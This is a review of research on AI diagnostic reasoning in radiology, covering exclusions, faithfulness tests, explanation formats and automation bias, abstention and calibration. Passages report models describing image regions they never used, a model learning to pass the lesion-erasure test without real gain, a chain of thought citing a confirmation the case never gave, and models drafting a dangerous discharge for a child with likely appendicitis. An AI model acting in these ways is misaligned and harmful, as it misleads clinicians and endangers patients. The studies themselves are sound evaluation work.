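Suppose a patient with a cough and fever has an upright chest X-ray that shows an opacity at the base of the right lung. The system's leading diagnosis is pneumonia. The main alternative is complete collapse of the right lower lobe, in which that part of the lung loses its air and shrinks. An empty exclusion might read, "Collapse was considered, but the overall appearance favors pneumonia." The table uses illustrative percentages to show how a valid exclusion differs.

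| Part | Empty exclusion | Valid exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | Collapse | Complete collapse of the right lower lobe |
| Expected finding | None given | Signs of lost volume: a raised right diaphragm, or a heart or windpipe drawn to the right |
| Where sought | "Overall appearance" | Both sides of the diaphragm, the heart borders and the windpipe |
| Result | None given | Absent: all are clearly visible and in their normal positions |
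| Weight | "Favors pneumonia" | Signs occur in 95% of such collapses and 10% of the other candidates, so the probability of collapse falls from 20% to 1.4% |

The empty exclusion may be correct, but it gives a radiologist nothing to check. The valid one includes claims that could be false, such as where the diaphragm sits. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption that 95% of such collapses produce these signs. If the figure were 60%, the probability of collapse would fall only to 10%, and the system should describe collapse as less likely rather than excluded.

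The label "not assessable" also keeps the system from ruling out a condition just because its usual sign is missing. If the patient was lying flat, for example, fluid around the lung could have spread out behind it instead of collecting visibly at the base. The missing sign would then be poor evidence against fluid, so the system should keep fluid on its list and recommend another view or an ultrasound scan.

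Separate entries also make an error easier to correct. *MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own failures and separates visual misreadings from errors in differential diagnosis. The model gets a hint to look at the image again after a misreading, and a hint to compare the features that distinguish the diseases after an error in differential diagnosis. In the example, the model would need to look at the X-ray again if it had described the diaphragm wrongly, but it would need better medical information if it had the wrong figure for how often collapse raises the diaphragm.

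A model can report examining a region of an image without having done so. *S-Chain* (2025) found that a medical model trained on text descriptions often named anatomical structures but made little use of the coordinates marking the relevant region. Training that tied the reasoning to those regions improved the match between the two.

### Testing an exclusion

An exclusion can be complete and correct even if the model never examined the image, because most findings are absent in most patients. If 5% of patients had a collapsed lobe, a system that always reported "no signs of lost volume" would be right 95% of the time. Mistral Small 4 came close to doing this in Lotfinia and colleagues' study. It answered yes to only 8% of questions about whether a finding was present, although the correct answer was yes for about 60%. A test of exclusions therefore has to include images in which the finding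 is present.

One way to test whether a model examined a region is to alter or hide it. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used software to erase lesions and fill the gaps with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. Nine commercial models still reported the finding in 41 to 62% of the 219 erased images, which included X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound scans and colonoscopies. On a separate set of images, three recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4, still reported 32 to 42% of the erased lesions.

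Software does not always remove a lesion completely. Specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures they judged, but even on those 20, the nine models reported the finding 43% of the time. A model can also learn to pass this test. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 10% of the erased lesions. On unedited pairs of colonoscopy images from the same patients, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model they started from.

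Erasing a lesion tests a claim that something is present. To test an exclusion, researchers would have to add the missing finding, such as a raised diaphragm, and check whether the model still makes the exclusion. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a similar method for general images. The method alters the features a model cites as evidence and checks both the new answer and the new explanation. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) points out that such tests show how the output responds to an edit but not what happens inside the model.

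Covering a region is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region, one radiologist changed 38% of their correct answers and another changed 13%. Radiologists can often infer a finding from what remains visible, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the region. A changed answer may only be a reaction to the black rectangle, so the test also needs a rectangle elsewhere on the image.

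Researchers could test the exclusion of collapse by substituting an X-ray from a patient who has it. If the model still reports a normal diaphragm, its exclusion probably did not come from the image. This test avoids artificial edits, but another patient's X-ray differs in many ways, so the model might respond to a breathing tube or the patient's position instead of the diaphragm. Using two X-rays of the same patient, taken before and after the collapse, would reduce this problem.

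Replacing the X-ray with a blank or irrelevant picture is a much less useful test. When Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma received random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer they gave about a finding was "no". A model that had excluded a finding would therefore still exclude it after the swap, whether or not it had used the original X-ray.

A second program can check the image for the finding named in the exclusion. If it detects a raised diaphragm where the model reported a normal one, a radiologist knows where to look. But detectors also make mistakes. The image-only classifier in Lotfinia and colleagues' study answered 72% of questions about findings correctly. Covering the marked region changed only 6% of its correct answers, so it may often have relied on other parts of the image. Agreement between the two programs makes the finding more credible, but it does not show how the language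 model reached its conclusion.

In a blinded review, radiologists can record whether the finding is present before they see the model's text, so that the text does not influence them. They can then judge whether the region was assessable and whether the model gave the finding reasonable weight. Reading the text alone can reveal faulty logic, as in Savage and colleagues' count of errors, but it may miss an invented finding that fits the argument. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of correct answers from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, came with a flawed rationale, most often because the model had misinterpreted the image.

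Radiologists do not always agree on a finding, and they may agree even less on the cause of an error. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, two radiologists gave the same answer on 81% of 200 X-rays. When they classified the likely causes of 22 answers, nearly all of them wrong, they chose the same category for only seven. A radiologist can establish that the diaphragm is normal, but finding out whether the model would have noticed an abnormal one requires an altered or swapped image.

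## Are radiologists better served by a differential or by a single reasoned diagnosis?

A radiologist can reject an AI system's diagnosis, so the explanation matters even if the model wrote it after reaching the diagnosis. The explanation could help the radiologist notice an error, or make the error more convincing and add to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In one randomized trial, radiologists did better with a single explained diagnosis than with a differential, but the model was also right more often when it gave a single diagnosis, which could account for most of the difference.

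### A trial of three formats

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

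The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third saw a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

| Advice | Radiologists | Model's accuracy | Gain over no advice, in points (95% interval) | Agreed with a right diagnosis | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
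|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | | |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five-item differential | 30 | 65% first, 80% anywhere on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was also right. For the differential, they refer to the first diagnosis on the list.

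Only the chain of thought reliably improved accuracy, and it beat the differential by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists check the advice. They suggest that a list of named options may keep radiologists from thinking of others, as in Fischhoff's fault-tree experiment. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warned that short answers and "unelaborated lists" can create misplaced confidence in the AI's suggestions.

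### An eye tumor missing from the list

In one case, a 59-year-old woman had four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. MRI showed a mass in the eye socket. Other scans showed many masses in her liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormally dense areas in her spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented middle layer of the eye.

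GPT-4's chain of thought correctly named metastatic melanoma of the eye. Its differential listed metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, inflammatory pseudotumor, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma. The differential also suggested that the mass in the eye socket could have spread from elsewhere, when the cancer had started in the eye. A radiologist who relied on this list might have recommended searching for the original cancer elsewhere in the body.

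The differential gave a reason against each alternative. For example, it called lymphoma less likely because it would not typically cause such extensive disease in the liver and spine. "Unelaborated" is not quite the right word, then, and the differentials in the trial were slightly longer on average than the chains of thought (209 words versus 189). But every reason in this example relied on findings already stated in the case description. The prompt asked the model to list and explain diagnoses, and did not require it to look for evidence on the image that would rule any of them out.

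The chain of thought reached the right diagnosis but overstated the evidence for it. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it cited the surgical removal of the eye, although the case description gave no laboratory result. It mentioned no other disease and no evidence against melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues therefore compared a list of diagnoses with a single diagnosis when the model had tested neither against the image.

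### Better format or better advice?

GPT-4's chain of thought was right in 16 of the 20 cases, but the first diagnosis on its differential was right in only 13. Suppose, for illustration, that the format itself has no effect, and that radiologists name the right disease 90% of the time when the leading diagnosis is right and 25% when it is wrong. They would then average 77% with the chain of thought and 67% with the differential, a gap about as large as the one in the trial.

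Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by adjusting for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After the adjustment, the odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with the chain of thought as with the differential. But they normally count a differential as correct if the right disease is anywhere among the five. Both formats were 80% accurate by that rule, so an adjustment based on it would not correct for the three cases in which the right disease was listed second.

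They also ran a comparison limited to cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. In these cases, the advantage of the chain of thought disappeared. Radiologists were right 94% of the time with it, 96% with the differential, 90% with the diagnosis only and 78% without advice. These percentages come from just eight cases. The model was probably right in all of them, because radiologists who saw the differential repeated the model's errors too often to have reached 96% otherwise. The comparison suggests that the format hardly matters when the advice is right, but it provides almost no evidence about which format helps radiologists catch an error.

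The evidence about errors comes from very few cases. The model was wrong in four cases with the chain of thought, in five with the diagnosis only and in at most seven with the differential. These were not all the same cases, and some wrong diagnoses are more plausible than others. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong diagnosis also may not have been following the model, since the same image may have misled both. To tell whether the model had influenced them, the researchers would have needed each radiologist's own diagnosis before the advice appeared.

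Spitzer and colleagues' explanation for why the chain of thought succeeded does not fit their results very well. If the reasoning had helped radiologists catch errors, those who saw it should have rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw only a diagnosis, but the two groups rejected it about equally often. When the chain of thought reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound, so they seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

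The high rate of agreement with wrong differentials, at least twice the rate for a bare diagnosis, is harder to dismiss. In three cases the right disease was second on the list, so radiologists who treated the list as a set of alternatives to test should often have chosen it. A ranked list with reasons may lead radiologists to assume that the model has already compared the diagnoses, so they accept the first one. This is a plausible form of automation bias, and a good reason to show doctors a differential only with the evidence that separates its top two diagnoses.

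A fairer trial would use the same leading diagnosis in every format and include many cases where that diagnosis was wrong. It would also test a format that presents the image evidence for and against the strongest alternative. The researchers should also record the radiologists' confidence, because a format could leave their accuracy unchanged but make them less sure of their wrong answers.

### Convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses

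Song and colleagues' chest imaging study also examined how readers responded to the quality of an explanation. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, they answered in multiple-choice format, first unaided and then with advice from one of two models assigned at random. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o, an older model, worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

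AuntMinnie reports that higher-quality explanations made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Suppose readers would otherwise reject 20% of right suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones. Those odds ratios would change the rates to about 16% and 42%. Over 100 cases, the effect would depend heavily on the model:

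| Model's accuracy | Extra right suggestions accepted | Extra wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | About 3 | About 3 |
| 27% | About 1 | About 9 |

Two cases illustrate both effects. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection of the lungs. Three of five readers initially chose the wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's excellent explanation. A 50-year-old woman with a lump on her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model diagnosed synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and supported this with a detailed description of a well-defined nodule that took up contrast strongly and unevenly. That description could fit more than one kind of tumor, but four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

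The odds ratios do not prove that better writing caused readers to accept the errors. A wrong diagnosis that fits the scan well is easier to explain convincingly, and readers might have accepted it even with a poor explanation. To isolate the effect of the writing, researchers would have to give some readers a good explanation of a wrong diagnosis and others a poor explanation of the same diagnosis.

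Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis (0.80). However, Kim and colleagues cite a mammography study in which both experienced and inexperienced readers were prone to automation bias.

An explanation can also mislead without making a persuasive argument. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) gave 220 physicians right or wrong AI advice with different kinds of explanation. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians may rely too much on an AI system that points to a specific area of an X-ray. Marking an area shows the radiologist where to look, but it does not establish that the area is abnormal or that the suggested cause is correct.

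In a study of skin disease, clinicians wrote differentials for images and did best when they saw only a model's prediction, without an explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, tested several kinds of explanation. Among people without medical training, explanations from a language model increased confidence even when the model was wrong, and users often found vague explanations more convincing. The researchers suggest having users commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice, although the British GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial did best with an early list of possible diagnoses.

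### Who benefits from a differential

The differential in Spitzer and colleagues' trial gave little help to experienced radiologists, but several other studies found that a model's suggestions helped trainees. These studies did not compare a differential with a single explained diagnosis, so they show only that a differential can be useful.

In Kim and colleagues' study, residents included the right disease among their three diagnoses in 61% of cases with the chatbot and 47% with an ordinary internet search. Their confidence was about the same with both. The chatbot named an average of 7.6 diseases per case, so the residents still had to choose between them. In 13 of the 73 cases in which it named the right disease, the resident left that disease out of the final answer. The researchers had marked each abnormality with an arrow, so the study largely tested interpretation rather than detection.

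Brief instruction made the same kind of tool more useful. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine residents a tutorial of up to 10 minutes. The tutorial instructed them to describe a finding's location and appearance in detail and included a prompt requesting three ranked diagnoses with explanations.

| Method | Right disease among three | High or very high confidence |
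|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 32% | 18% |
| Chatbot before the tutorial | 45% | 31% |
| Chatbot after the tutorial | 63% | 54% |

Accuracy nearly doubled from the first method to the last, while the share of confident answers tripled. The residents may have been right to be more confident, but the averages do not show whether their confidence rose mainly on the cases they got right. They also all used the three methods in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

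A larger brain MRI study compared readers with different levels of experience. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that 12 readers described 40 scans and gave their three most likely diagnoses. They could then revise these after seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions, which were based on their descriptions. The last column shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and two other models working from the same descriptions.

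| Readers | Before suggestions | After suggestions | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43% | 63% | 63–67% |
| Radiology residents | 60% | 74% | 72–78% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83% | 88% | 79–84% |

The least experienced readers gained the most, even though they wrote the least accurate and complete descriptions and so received the worst suggestions. With the suggestions, both groups of residents did about as well as the models alone. The neuroradiologists did slightly better than the models, but their gain of 4.4 points could have been due to chance. All the readers also got a second look at each case, which by itself could have raised their scores a little.

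Another study by Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest imaging. OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026) reports that five thoracic radiologists and five residents read 93 complex cases, chose a diagnosis and described the main findings. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses from each description without seeing the images. According to Omnicuris, the residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2%, while the thoracic radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly.

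The residents did better with the model's help than without it, and better than the model alone, which was right 60.4% of the time using their descriptions. They could see the images, so they could reject suggestions that did not fit. Gemini did worse when it read the images itself (52.7%) than when it used people's descriptions (63.9%), so a radiologist's observations still helped a fairly recent model. However, according to AJR (2026), the journal that published the study, using a language model can hinder diagnostic reasoning as well as improve it.

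These results fit Spitzer and colleagues' trial reasonably well, because experienced radiologists often already know the diseases on a list and need help deciding between them.

### Broader lists without better first choices

A differential can improve a doctor's list of diagnoses much more than it improves the doctor's leading diagnosis. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, an older Google model trained for medical reasoning, with 20 internal medicine physicians. Two physicians read each of 302 difficult published cases and listed up to ten diagnoses. One then revised the list using ordinary search tools, and the other used both search tools and AMIE.

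| | Right disease first | Right disease among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before assistance | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians after using search tools | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

Compared with the search tools, AMIE raised the share of lists containing the right disease by about 7 percentage points, but it raised the share with the right disease first by less than 1 point. It helped physicians think of the right diagnosis but didn't make them much better at choosing it from the list. This matters in radiology because the leading diagnosis often determines what happens to the patient next.

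Physicians using AMIE added the right disease to their list in 73 cases and dropped it in 11. Those using search tools added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. AMIE therefore seldom led physicians to drop the right disease, or at least no more often than search tools did.

Spitzer and colleagues point out that physicians who used a model's differentials sometimes did worse than the model alone. In McDuff and colleagues' study, physicians did much better after seeing AMIE's differentials than before, so their doing worse than AMIE does not mean that the differentials harmed them. They listed the right disease among their ten diagnoses less often than AMIE did partly because they stuck to their original diagnoses, which is anchoring rather than automation bias. Doctors can make either error with the same tool, rejecting good suggestions on some cases and accepting bad ones on others.

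One physician said that on complex cases AMIE still tended to draw conclusions from isolated symptoms instead of considering the whole case. This is close to single-finding inference, even though the model routinely listed ten diagnoses. The physicians also wanted the model to indicate when it was unsure, to help them decide how far to trust its suggestions.

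## What does a differential cost, and when is it safer not to name a diagnosis?

The doctor who requested a scan has to act on the radiologist's report. Each extra disease in a differential takes time to read and may lead to another scan or a biopsy, but a disease missing from the list may go untreated. An AI system can also avoid an unsupported conclusion by abstaining, which means declining to name a diagnosis or passing the case to a person.

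### What referring doctors want

Most doctors who request scans want a diagnosis. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, from South Africa, 129 of 144 clinicians (89.6%) preferred the radiologist to give a diagnosis in the final comment, and 91.7% rejected reports that contained only findings. Radiology Business' *4 takeaways from a survey of hundreds of referrers* reports that in another survey, 39% said the diagnosis was often missing from reports. A system that abstained by listing only its findings would frustrate most of these doctors.

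*The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) cites evidence that referring doctors regard long, complex reports as less reliable, possibly because they suspect the radiologist of obscuring something. McCoubrie also distinguishes hedging, which evades commitment, from stating uncertainty clearly. For a ring-enhancing brain lesion, "abscess, tumor or demyelination cannot be excluded" is a hedge. "Abscess is most likely, metastasis remains possible, and a biopsy would decide" is just as uncertain but gives the doctor a next step.

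A radiologist can express doubt in even fewer words with a certainty score. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites a study in which radiologists' certainty scores for appendicitis on CT scans correlated strongly with what pathologists found after surgery.

### Follow-up tests and delay

According to McCoubrie, radiologists recommend additional tests up to 30% of the time, and referring doctors do not follow 20 to 50% of radiologists' recommendations. So 1,000 reports could contain 300 recommendations, of which 60 to 150 would not be followed. *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention to Improve the Clarity* gives a higher range for imaging recommendations that are not followed, from a quarter to two-thirds. Some of the tests that were not done were probably unnecessary, but patients who needed one may have been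 diagnosed late.

Doctors are less likely to follow a recommendation if it is conditional or has no time frame. A long differential that ends with "consider further imaging" is therefore a poor way to get an important test done.

A differential can also lead to too many tests. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) describes a survey of hospital doctors in which 63% wanted any further imaging recommended by a radiologist to happen automatically. Under that policy, an AI system that recommended imaging for every alternative diagnosis would generate a scan for each one. Alerts can also become too common. In a study that McCoubrie cites, 46% of emergency reports contained a finding that called for an alert under American guidance. If a system also sent an alert for every dangerous disease on its list, doctors might start to ignore them.

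None of these figures compares long differentials with short ones, so they can't show how many procedures or days of delay an extra diagnosis causes. The burden probably depends less on the number of diseases listed than on what the report recommends doing about each one.

### When leaving a disease out costs more

The case for a longer list is that missing a serious disease can do far more harm than an unnecessary test. Suppose a test would reliably find the disease and early treatment would prevent the harm. The test is then worthwhile when

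probability of the disease > cost of the test ÷ harm of missing the disease

If missing a brain abscess is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the threshold for scanning is 0.5%, so a 2% probability of abscess justifies a scan. If the only useful test is a brain biopsy, and missing the abscess is just 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold rises to 5%. The abscess should stay on the list, but a 2% probability would not justify the biopsy. These ratios are illustrative, though a high one is reasonable for a disease as dangerous as a brain abscess.

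The same reasoning can determine when a system should abstain. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, which used camera images of the bladder instead of radiology scans, assigned a cost of 2 to a missed tumor, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to an abstention. The researchers then searched for the probability thresholds that gave the lowest total cost on 287 images. For a perfectly calibrated model that gives a tumor a probability p, the expected costs are:

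- 2p for reporting no tumor
- 1 − p for reporting a tumor
- 0.15 for abstaining

Abstaining therefore has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of a tumor is between 7.5% and 85%. A penalty of 2 seems low for a missed cancer. If it were 20, the model would have to abstain at any probability from 0.75% to 85%, and a person would have to review many more images. An overconfident model would undermine this method because it might report a 0.5% probability for patients whose actual risk was 10%.

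### Models that answer anyway

Several models in RadLE 2.0 would have scored better by answering less often, and language models also tend to answer written medical questions too often. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models between November 2025 and April 2026. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

The researchers took 990 multiple-choice questions from two sets, MedQA (based on US medical licensing exams) and AfriMed-QA (from African medical schools), and removed the correct option from half of them. They told the models to choose the best option or abstain if none was appropriate. They then repeated the test with a safety prompt that required the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

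They also used two sets of open-ended questions. The first was 861 health conversations from HealthBench, which has grading criteria written by physicians. The second was 191 adversarial questions that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. In these tests, a model failed if it gave confident or specific guidance when it should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty, sent the patient for care or refused. The table shows how often each model failed, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt.

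| Model | MedQA, right option removed | AfriMed-QA, right option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 64% → 42% | 68% → 47% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 81% → 65% | 82% → 66% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 75% → 29% | 73% → 34% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 55% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
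| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 78% → 53% | 74% → 48% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt reduced the average rate of wrongful answers from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also became less accurate on the questions that still had a right answer, so some of its new caution was indiscriminate. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by an average of only 1 percentage point.

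The remaining 48% may overstate the danger, because a model trained on exams might choose the closest available option even when its confidence in that option is low. The HealthBench results are harder to dismiss. When a patient's question lacked important details but showed no sign of danger, the models answered too soon in 73 to 96% of cases with the ordinary prompt. When a similarly vague question suggested an emergency, they failed in only 5 to 36%. The models seem to have responded more to signs of danger than to missing information.

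In one HealthBench case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause or context. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential and interim advice before recommending follow-up care, and scored 0.08. With the safety prompt, it scored 0.75 for a reply that briefly mentioned possible causes, urged the patient to see a healthcare provider and explained when to seek emergency care.

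A reply can therefore list many causes without being restrained. Grok's first reply named many possibilities but gave advice as if it had enough information. The two replies differed in other ways, so the scores do not prove that the list itself did harm. A doctor might also have found the list more useful than a patient would.

On the adversarial questions, the safety prompt reduced average failures only from 78% to 65%, and every model still failed on more than half. One question described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis, then told the model to write notes discharging the child from the emergency department with oral antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the dangerous discharge under both prompts, sometimes after naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

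Comparisons between the models need some caution. GPT-5.4 graded the open-ended replies, including its own, and scored best on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the replies, and the two graders agreed fairly well on which were premature. The rankings also changed from test to test. Claude was the most likely to choose an invalid option but the least likely to fail on an adversarial question.

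### Asking the same question repeatedly

Software can also decide whether to withhold a model's answer. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested a method based on how much a model's answers vary:

1. Ask the model the same question about the same image 15 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary.
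2. Have the model compare the answers and group those with the same meaning, so that "brain abscess" and "abscess in the brain" count as one answer.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are scattered.
4. Withhold the answer if the scatter exceeds a threshold.

The measure of scatter is discrete semantic entropy:

entropy = −[the sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × log₁₀(that share)]

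The entropy is 0 if all 15 answers agree and 1.18 if they all differ. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, and both allow more disagreement than one might expect. If a model answers "abscess" nine times and "glioblastoma" six times, the entropy is 0.29, which passes even the stricter threshold. A 4, 4, 4 and 3 split among four diagnoses falls just below 0.6, so it passes the looser one.

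The table shows how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did on 706 questions about medical images. The number of right answers in each row is calculated from the separate results for the two datasets, because the combined accuracy printed for the 0.6 threshold (62.9%) appears to be a misprint.

| Rule | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 706 (100%) | 365 | 341 | 52% |
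| Answer if entropy is at most 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 329 | 170 | 66% |
| Answer if entropy is at most 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 255 | 79 | 76% |

The strictest rule prevented 262 wrong answers but also withheld 110 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm withholding an answer does. If a wrong answer counts as 1 unit of harm and a withheld answer as 0.15, the totals for the three rules are 341, 201 and 135, so the strictest is best. If a withheld answer counts as 0.7, perhaps because no radiologist is available until the next day, the totals are 341, 315 and 339, and the middle rule is best.

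The increase in accuracy also looks more useful for diagnosis than it is. Many of the questions were only about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ. These made up 53% of all questions but 88% of those that GPT-4o answered under the strictest rule. If its accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, this change in the mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 69%. The filter mostly withheld answers to hard kinds of questions, which is sensible, but it was worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same kind of question.

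Repeated questioning also misses errors that a model makes consistently. On questions about abnormalities, 31 of GPT-4.1's answers passed the stricter threshold, but only three of them were right. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say radiologists should still verify the answers. They estimate that the method costs about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o and takes about six seconds, so cost is less of an obstacle than these errors.

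### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to attach a realistic confidence to what it writes. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained Google's MedGemma to do this for chest X-ray reports. Their method, ConRad, works in four steps:

1. The model writes a report and a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers convert to a number p between 0 and 1.
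2. A second language model compares the report with the radiologist's own and gives it a quality score s between 0 and 1.
3. The first model receives a reward that is highest when p equals s.
4. Training makes the confidence statements that earned higher rewards more likely, without training the model to write different findings.

The reward is proportional to

s × ln(p) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

For a poor report with a quality of 0.3, a confidence of 90% scores −1.64 and a confidence of 30% scores −0.61. The model therefore scores higher by giving the poor report low confidence.

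Training reduced the expected calibration error for whole reports from 0.64 to 0.11. But the reports had an average quality of only about 0.25, so a model that gave every report a confidence of 25% would also look well calibrated. A better test is whether the model gives higher confidence to better reports. The correlation between confidence and quality rose from 0.14 to 0.43, so training did help the model distinguish better reports from worse ones, which Platt scaling, the correction that Byun and colleagues tested, could not have done.

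In another version, the model rated each sentence separately. The table shows what happened when the researchers kept only sentences above a certain confidence.

| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% |
| Confidence of 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| Confidence of 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| Confidence of 10 | 53 | 64% |

More than a third of the 53 sentences with the highest confidence were still unsupported. Keeping only those sentences also removed so much correct content that the average quality score fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist instead of deleting them.

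Flagging individual sentences cannot reveal a finding that the model missed, because the report has no sentence about it. A score for the whole report can reflect an omission, but the radiologist cannot tell from it where to look. When three raters reviewed 50 reports, their ratings correlated only weakly with the model's confidence (0.27, up from 0.07 before training).

### Abstaining on a single finding

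A system doesn't have to withhold a whole report because it is unsure about one finding. *Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment* (2019) describes a model that estimates its uncertainty about a particular finding on a chest X-ray. For each finding, the model produces two numbers, α and β, which represent the evidence for and against it:

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (α + β)

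If α and β are both 1, the uncertainty is 1, because the model has almost no evidence. If both are 10, the probability of the finding is still 50%, but the uncertainty is only 0.1, because the model has plenty of evenly balanced evidence. The system gives no result when the uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold. For one abnormality, withholding half the cases raised the F1 score for negative results to above 0.99. Uncertainty also tended to be higher on images whose original labels an expert committee had corrected, so the measure detected some cases that people also found hard.

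This method could keep a system from inferring a diagnosis from a single finding when the finding itself is doubtful. If the system cannot determine whether there is fluid around the lung, it could leave that question open and still report a clear fracture. But the method would not prevent an error when the system correctly detects the fluid and then attributes it to the wrong disease.

Some systems need to withhold far less than half their answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a version of LLaVA-Med classified 1,000 images and made 34 errors. The researchers' rule withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong and six were correct. Accuracy rose from 96.6% on all the images to 97.8% on the remaining 982, which still included 22 errors.

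Researchers compare systems without choosing a single threshold by plotting the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered. The area under this curve is smaller when a system makes fewer errors and withholds answers on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. By this measure, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *AT-CXR* that a chest X-ray system that could decide, escalate or defer did better than both conventional classifiers and vision-language models that had no special training. The test used a balanced set of X-rays, so its results might not carry over to a hospital where most scans are normal.

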